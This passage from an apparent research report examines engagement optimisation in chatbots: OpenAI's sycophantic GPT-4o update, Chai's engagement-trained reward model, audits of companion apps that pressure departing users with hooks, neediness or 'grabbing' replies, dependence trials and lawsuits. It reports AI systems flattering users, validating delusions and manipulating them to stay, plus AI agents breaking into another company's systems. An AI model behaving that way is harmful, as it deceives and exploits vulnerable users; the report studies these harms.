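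### The New York Times investigation

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI had started tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

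Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to test on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The company released HH despite reservations within Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

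After the rollback, OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. In its announcement of that version, reproduced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), OpenAI had promised a model that felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". But chief executive Sam Altman wrote during the scandal that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

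Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH is unlikely to account for most of the cases, since it was public for only about four days. Altman and other leaders had been getting emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and users continued to have crises through the summer. If GPT-4o contributed, the versions before and after HH probably did more of the harm.

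A collection of cases also can't show how common such crises were, or how many would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company based this estimate on conversations sampled after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-4o had made such signs more common.

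### Where the two accounts differ

| Point | OpenAI | New York Times | Basis for the newspaper's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Users preferred it and came back more often | Four unnamed employees |
| Testers' doubts | Some felt the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior discussed sycophancy in its own Slack channel | Three unnamed employees, and one unnamed team member who said HH felt off |
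| Launch decision | Positive signals from users outweighed the doubts | Performance metrics outweighed the doubts | Consistent with OpenAI's statement |
| Cause | Several changes combined, including the new reward signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked | No source named |
| Restored version | More balanced | Also sycophantic | Altman's public post |

The disagreement about the testers matters most. In OpenAI's account, experienced staff felt a vague unease that managers could reasonably have misread. According to the unnamed employees, a team responsible for judging the chatbot's tone had identified the exact problem before launch. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion happened outside the formal testing. The newspaper did not publish the messages, so outsiders can't tell how specific they were or whether the people who approved the launch had read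 them.

The employees' accounts support the claim that OpenAI used return rates to help choose which finished version to release. They don't establish that it trained the model directly on those rates. Later summaries make a stronger claim than these accounts support. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction.

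### How much the thumbs-up ratings explain

It is well established that OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, got positive results in an A/B test, and then launched the update. The claim that the ratings were the main cause of the flattery is an inference. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said that each of the combined changes may have played a part and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

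The inference is plausible. Shapira and colleagues found that optimizing against a reward model increased sycophancy on the questions where that reward model favored agreement. OpenAI's staff also investigated the cause and concluded that it was feedback. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used that feedback.

But there were other possible causes. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behavior. That would mean part of the problem came from instructions rather than training. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. And GG was already too flattering before the April update added the new signal.

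GG's flattery may have come from an older kind of user feedback. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift toward user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and significantly raised engagement, measured by daily active users. The longer text of their Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes how ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two replies they preferred, and how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

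People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on tests of science or reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. Engineers therefore kept using the method for later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. One person described the increase in daily users as a "'wow' bump".

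All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Journal gives no figure for the increase. If the sources are right, GPT-4o had been learning from its users' approval for about a year before the April update, and the general claim that training on approval made it flattering has better support than the specific claim about thumbs ratings.

OpenAI could settle the matter by retraining HH without the thumbs ratings, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much flattery remained. xAI ran a similar check on Grok's instructions, though retraining a model costs far more than deleting a line of text. OpenAI hasn't published the result of such a retraining, if it has done one, and outsiders can't do it themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that they can't even examine the last versions of GPT-4o. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the changing version that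 it offered to software developers, and the newest fixed copy it still provides dates from November 2024.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Most users immediately lost access to the old model. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers.

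Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for things like work, and 6% did both. Many people also objected to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how the hundreds of millions of other users felt.

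Wu's larger collection, of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, suggests that the dispute was also about how OpenAI treated its customers. People questioned whether newer models were adequate replacements and how the company decided to withdraw old ones. They had some reason to be suspicious. In late September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. So subscribers who paid for GPT-4o might not get it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

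The campaign counts against the view that people like flattery only on impulse. These users asked for GPT-4o by name months after a public scandal about its flattery, then paid for it and selected it from a menu, so their behavior matched their stated wishes. Some also said it had helped them a great deal. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

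However, they wanted a model that many of them had used for a year, not the April update, which had been gone for more than three months. They often valued the older model for creative work or its style as well as its warmth. Long use may also have changed what they wanted, as in the theoretical work on shifting preferences.

At a public question-and-answer session in October, Altman said some users loved GPT-4o but it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. Three months later OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

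That percentage understates the demand for GPT-4o, because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, including the free users who could not select the model. If 5% of users had been paying, for example, the same number of people would be 2% of those with a choice. Subscribers also had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat.

People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They said OpenAI officials had told staff that the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over users' suicides, breakdowns and other harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o".

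### A warmer GPT-5 and the push for daily users

According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies under 6% of the time in tests designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In early measurements from real conversations, excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

The new, safer chatbot was also less popular with some users. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees who could see the messages.

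The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began making ChatGPT friendlier. Customers could choose personalities such as "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI says that the requests for GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Warmth doesn't have to mean sycophancy, since a friend can be kind and still disagree. But the published measurements of sycophancy come from early versions of GPT-5, so they don't show whether the warmer versions stayed as frank.

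In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to Schechner and colleagues, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings blamed for the problems with the April update. They report that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of such training and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. ChatGPT still missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

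Some of OpenAI's later public changes discouraged behavior that could increase engagement. In October 2025, the company added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a later model, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Teasers are an obvious way to get users to send another message, but OpenAI didn't say in the release notes how the model came to use them or whether they kept people chatting. They may have been an accidental feature of the model's style, like the emoji in Meta's chatbots.

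### The three tests applied

OpenAI's own statements are enough to establish an engagement objective. The company trained the April model partly on thumbs ratings and launched it after a test that counted ratings and usage. OpenAI later said that it does not measure success by time spent, which is compatible with both facts. The more specific claim that daily return visits helped HH win depends on the anonymous accounts.

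The second test depends on what raised the measure. HH did better than the alternatives with users, but the engineers had also been trying to improve its memory and its ability in science and coding. Users may have come back for those improvements and put up with the flattery, or they may have enjoyed the flattery most of all. The complaints on social media don't settle this, because the people who made them may have had different tastes from those in the A/B test. Turley's complaint about GPT-5 fits the idea that agreeableness had helped usage, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Separating these effects would take an A/B test between two versions that differed only in how much they flattered.

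There is better evidence that OpenAI did not want the behavior its April update produced. Its Model Spec already said that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI also withdrew the new version within four days, even though it had won the company's own test, but by then public ridicule had made it damaging to keep.

OpenAI's attitude to milder flattery is less clear. Altman had publicly acknowledged that the March version was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI restored it for hundreds of millions of people because it was better at math and coding than its predecessor.

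## Companion apps and emotional reliance: usage studies and court records

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so users' attachment to GPT-4o may have been a side effect. Companion apps are chatbots designed for an ongoing personal, emotional or romantic relationship with the user, and attachment is a large part of what they offer. Replika advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares", and Character.AI offers millions of user-created characters.

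### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company described how it optimized these bots in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). The paper argues that the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is.

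Meta paid annotators to pick the more engaging of two replies. Chai instead inferred what was engaging from its users' behavior:

1. It took a freely available language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland.
2. It labeled millions of past replies as good or bad according to what the user did next. Under one rule, a reply was good if the user went on to send at least two more messages. Under another, it was good if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply.
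3. It trained a smaller reward model to predict these labels.
4. In live conversations, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

In a conversation with ten replies, the first rule marks the first eight as good and the last two as bad. Like X's weight for replies, the rule does not account for why the user wrote back.

Chai then ran a 30-day A/B test on new users. The figures below compare each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

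| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 out of every 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 13. In shorter tests with more training data, conversations grew by about 51%. (The paper's abstract says "up to 70%", but the largest gain among its reported results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a better chatbot.)

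The first two rows show that "engagement" can mean quite different things even within one app. Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going made conversations much longer, but it improved retention only half as much as rewarding replies that users were content with. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this gap because it separates the impulse that prolongs a session from the decision to open the app again. Chai's test can't confirm that explanation because the company didn't ask users how they felt about their time on the app.

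Chai set out to increase engagement and succeeded. But Irvine and colleagues did not report what kinds of reply the reward model favored. The published figures would look the same whether the chatbot became funnier, more coherent, more flattering or more likely to discourage users from leaving. At this stage, Chai only filtered the chatbot's replies, without changing its parameters.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

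De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps say when a user tries to leave. In logs from three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell such as "goodbye" or "gtg", rising to more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six commercial apps and announce, after four exchanges, that it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of them classified the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest share (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies.

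The researchers next tested five of the tactics on people. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave each person either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

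| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint (the bot "grabs" the user's arm) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
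| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% and did not feature in the experiments. The shares add up to more than 100%, since a reply could use several tactics.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hook did so through curiosity and the others partly through anger, rather than through enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness. A metric that counts messages would record "I told you, I'm going" as engagement, even though the user is clearly saying they want to stop.

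The immediate gain is small. The tested tactics drew about 1.3 extra messages per use, on an average weighted by how often the apps used each one. If 12–23% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, an app would gain only 6 to 11 messages per 100 conversations. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different chatbots, but it suggests that manipulative replies to goodbyes can't alone explain why people spend so long on these apps.

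An app could also lose users this way. People who read the needy and coercive replies were much more inclined to quit, while those who read the hook were not. A company that selected for return visits might therefore drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the hook. The experiments can't show whether this happens over time, since nobody tracked whether participants came back. OpenAI later tried to reduce teasers, which are similar to the hook, in GPT-5.3 Instant.

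De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the tactics arise and whether designers know about them. Engagement training is one possibility, and Chai's method would favor such replies if they kept people typing. Yet of the five apps that used the tactics, Chai had the lowest share, despite its published record of training for engagement. Its system may have changed between 2023 and the audit. The tactics may also have more innocent causes. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters, and a character that a user wrote as a possessive boyfriend will respond possessively to a goodbye. A model trained on fiction can also pick up the habit from the many characters in novels who beg each other to stay.

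Flourish's clean result suggests that a product's purpose matters, but Flourish is only one app. The farewell study therefore meets the second of the three tests and leaves the first and third open. Chai's own paper meets the first but doesn't identify any unwanted behavior. A company could connect the two studies by checking whether its reward model scores a clingy goodbye higher than a polite one.

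### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Emotional dependence goes far beyond an extra minute of chat, and studying it takes weeks or months. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more emotionally expressive voice) with three types of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics and a free choice of topic).

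Participants spent more time with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4), but more engagement did not simply mean more dependence. Among people with similar amounts of use, those with the expressive voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text, though these advantages shrank among heavy users. Having personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than choosing their own topics did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

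People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but they did not assign people to light or heavy use. Someone going through a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

The favorable result for the expressive voice has a different weakness. It compares people with equal usage, although the voice itself increased usage. Such a comparison can make a design look harmless even if it makes people dependent by getting them to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season might explain the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks.

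Averages may also hide the people most at risk. In a parallel analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Most participants in the trial had never used a companion app, and those who had were more dependent at the end.

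#### Varying the warmth

A larger British study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), manipulated a chatbot's friendliness directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or sharing confidences. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the same model, from cold to very warm. In one trial, 2,028 adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 adults had a single conversation.

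At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. The difference in attachment grew over the month, with users of the warm versions averaging 6 points sadder than users of the cold ones when conversations ended. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. But they felt less understood over time, and their emotional health and loneliness were no better than those of people with a cold version.

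Psychologists distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, though the two usually go together. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. The finding comes from a month-long supervised study and is not evidence of addiction.

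Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest setting, 1.0, put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

A company that compared ratings after one conversation would choose the warmer model and overestimate how much people would like it a month later. Measuring return visits might not correct the mistake, because people could still want to use a chatbot, and keep returning to it, even as they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues asked about future intentions but scheduled the conversations themselves, so they could not observe how often people would have returned on their own.

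#### Living without the chatbot

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, a comparison the OpenAI–MIT trial lacked. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group met more people in person. The loneliness difference persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations, among those who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment. Mood and overall psychological well-being did not change measurably.

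But 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends or colleagues for help. A chatbot can apparently reduce human contact just by being useful, so a link between heavy use and loneliness isn't enough to show that an app manipulated anyone.

The closest evidence on a companion app itself comes from surveys. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intense use had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The estimated effects were tiny, at most 0.03 on a standardized scale. Using the app may have reduced the time people spent with others, or people who already had little company may have kept using it.

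### Whether attachment is a fault in a companion

A company that sells companionship can hardly claim that it didn't intend users to become attached. xAI went further and wrote jealousy into the instructions for its character Ani. For such products, the third test has to concern something narrower than attachment, such as obstructing users who want to leave or keeping people on the app after they stop enjoying it.

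Some users do benefit. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Flourish in which users became calmer and avoided a decline in well-being that occurred in the control group. Both effects were very small, at 0.04 on a standardized scale. Flourish used no manipulative goodbyes in the audit, but trial participants still used it on 3.5 days a week on average, more than the two days they were asked to.

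AI companions may also be less habit-forming than critics fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

The same person can benefit from a companion app and depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more problematic use. The app would look good for them in a study that measured only loneliness and bad in one that measured only dependence. Taking a companion away can also hurt users. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reported something like grief, and some GPT-4o users later reported the same.

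Kirk and colleagues suggest a useful comparison with human relationships, in which early excitement also fades but mutual understanding usually grows. By that standard, a good companion app would foster attachment that deepens as users feel better understood. In their trial, participants grew sadder at parting while feeling less understood. This combination is bad for users but may benefit a company that measures success by return visits.

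When a companion app tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye, its behavior is easier to judge than attachment in general, because the users have just said what they want. Someone who values the relationship can still object to a companion pressing them to stay when they want to go to bed. A company that truly did not want this could have its app say goodnight, and would lose a few messages per 100 conversations.

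### The cases against Character.AI

None of these trials focused on teenagers, who are at the center of the best-known lawsuits. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his conversations with one of its chatbots had contributed to his death, and that the company had made its characters seem human to keep users on the app. She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's two co-founders.

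The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true.

Garcia's suit was among several that Character.AI settled in early 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the company has also restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. The restriction on minors probably reduced activity on the app, which is evidence that the company did not want the harm, but the company imposed it only after families had sued.

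Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026 and released some previously redacted passages in October. Oberoi reports that the state alleges some chatbots encouraged users, including children, to harm themselves in 2025. The state also cites an email in which a user complained to the company about a chatbot's hostile replies. Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior. The passages concern dangerous and abusive replies, not attempts to prolong conversations. A badly written character or a failed filter could produce such replies, and nothing in them suggests that an engagement objective caused them.

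Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, to arrange a court-supervised sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt and says the company attributed its failure to high development costs. Fang and colleagues cite figures suggesting that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, and that Character.AI once handled 20,000 queries a second. This heavy use evidently did not bring in enough revenue to cover the company's costs.

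On December 2 the company announced the winning bids. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the newly formed Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

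The sale still needed a court hearing in December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states had moved to block it over the privacy of children's chats. The attorneys general say the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The conversations that made the app absorbing are among the assets for sale, and a new owner will decide what the chatbots optimize for.

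### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe, particularly to parents, although they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide and violence.

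To support their case, the states allege that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and make people dependent. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models and those models' imitation of human emotion. Bernard and Hendrix note that these claims resemble earlier ones against social media companies, including those that Meta settled in August.

OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update supports part of this allegation, because the company acknowledged the sycophancy and the use of thumbs-up ratings in training. This doesn't establish intent, since a company can reward flattery without having foreseen it. To prove manipulation, the states would need evidence that OpenAI knew the training rewarded flattery and valued it for that reason. Proving deception about safety might only require showing that the company knew of the danger and told parents otherwise.

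Private plaintiffs have made related claims. Four more people sued on the same day with help from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen cases against OpenAI. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought one of the earlier suits. In its response, OpenAI denied causing his death, attributed the harm partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

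The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. It focuses on a cyberattack in July, when OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Growth here is a commercial goal, and the attack had nothing to do with keeping users in conversation. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

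No published account of these cases reports that a court has found Character.AI or OpenAI liable. Garcia's case ended without a trial, and the nine state suits filed in October and November were less than two months old in early December. Bankruptcy may further delay any judgment against Character.AI because it normally pauses private lawsuits, although states can usually continue to enforce their own laws.

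Settlements also leave the evidence about engagement untested. A trial could reveal A/B test results, the labels used in training and any warnings from staff. Outsiders have seen such records for Facebook only because someone leaked them. For a companion app, the most useful record would show what the company did when a safer version of a character lost users.

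## Experiments on users: do people reward flattery?

Companies seldom publish what their users rewarded, but researchers can show people a flattering answer and a frank one and record which they prefer. The results depend on what the researchers ask. People can rate how good an answer seems at the time or predict whether they will return, but almost none of these experiments observed whether they actually came back, which is what companies measure as retention.

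### Agreement in preference data

Most of this research builds on Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The team, mostly at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, started with 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's training data. For each pair, a paid worker had picked the more helpful reply. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's own views. They then fitted a formula to the workers' choices:

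chance of preferring reply A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability, as in reward model training.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply won, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so of two otherwise equal replies, the one that shared the user's views would win at most about 56 times in 100. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

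The same team then tested replies to 266 misconceptions. They generated thousands of sycophantic answers to each one and kept the most convincing. Claude 2's reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges compared the sycophantic answers only with explained corrections. They also tended to prefer the corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

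These judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the experiment tested whether a well-written falsehood could fool them, not whether people like being agreed with.

Agreement also isn't always a fault, since users are sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took this into account in grading almost 42,000 interactions from three collections of human choices. The first was the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. The second came from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. The third, Community Alignment, drew on annotators in five countries. The figures below give the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

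| What the user claimed | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference for replies that agree with users who are right. The last Chatbot Arena figure is troubling because people there favored agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. But the collections differ in many other ways, including the instructions people received and the replies they compared, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

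### Advice about a quarrel

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts, where bad advice can hurt someone outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of them, with 1,604 participants. An expanded version with the same title, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

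They began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. Their summary figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which appears to be an average of three differences in percentage points:

- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and models scored 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault in a dispute, models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose posts that the forum had judged against the poster.
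- On statements describing lies, irresponsibility and other potentially harmful acts, models endorsed 47%.

The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only replies in which the model explicitly took a side. A typical model did so in about 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice. The models were therefore very likely to approve when they gave a verdict, but in most replies they didn't give one.

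In the first experiment, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. They read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the poster's side, or one in the same style that said the poster was in the wrong. The experiment added for the journal repeated the first but told some people that a human had written the reply. In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

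The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, AI or human label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
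| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

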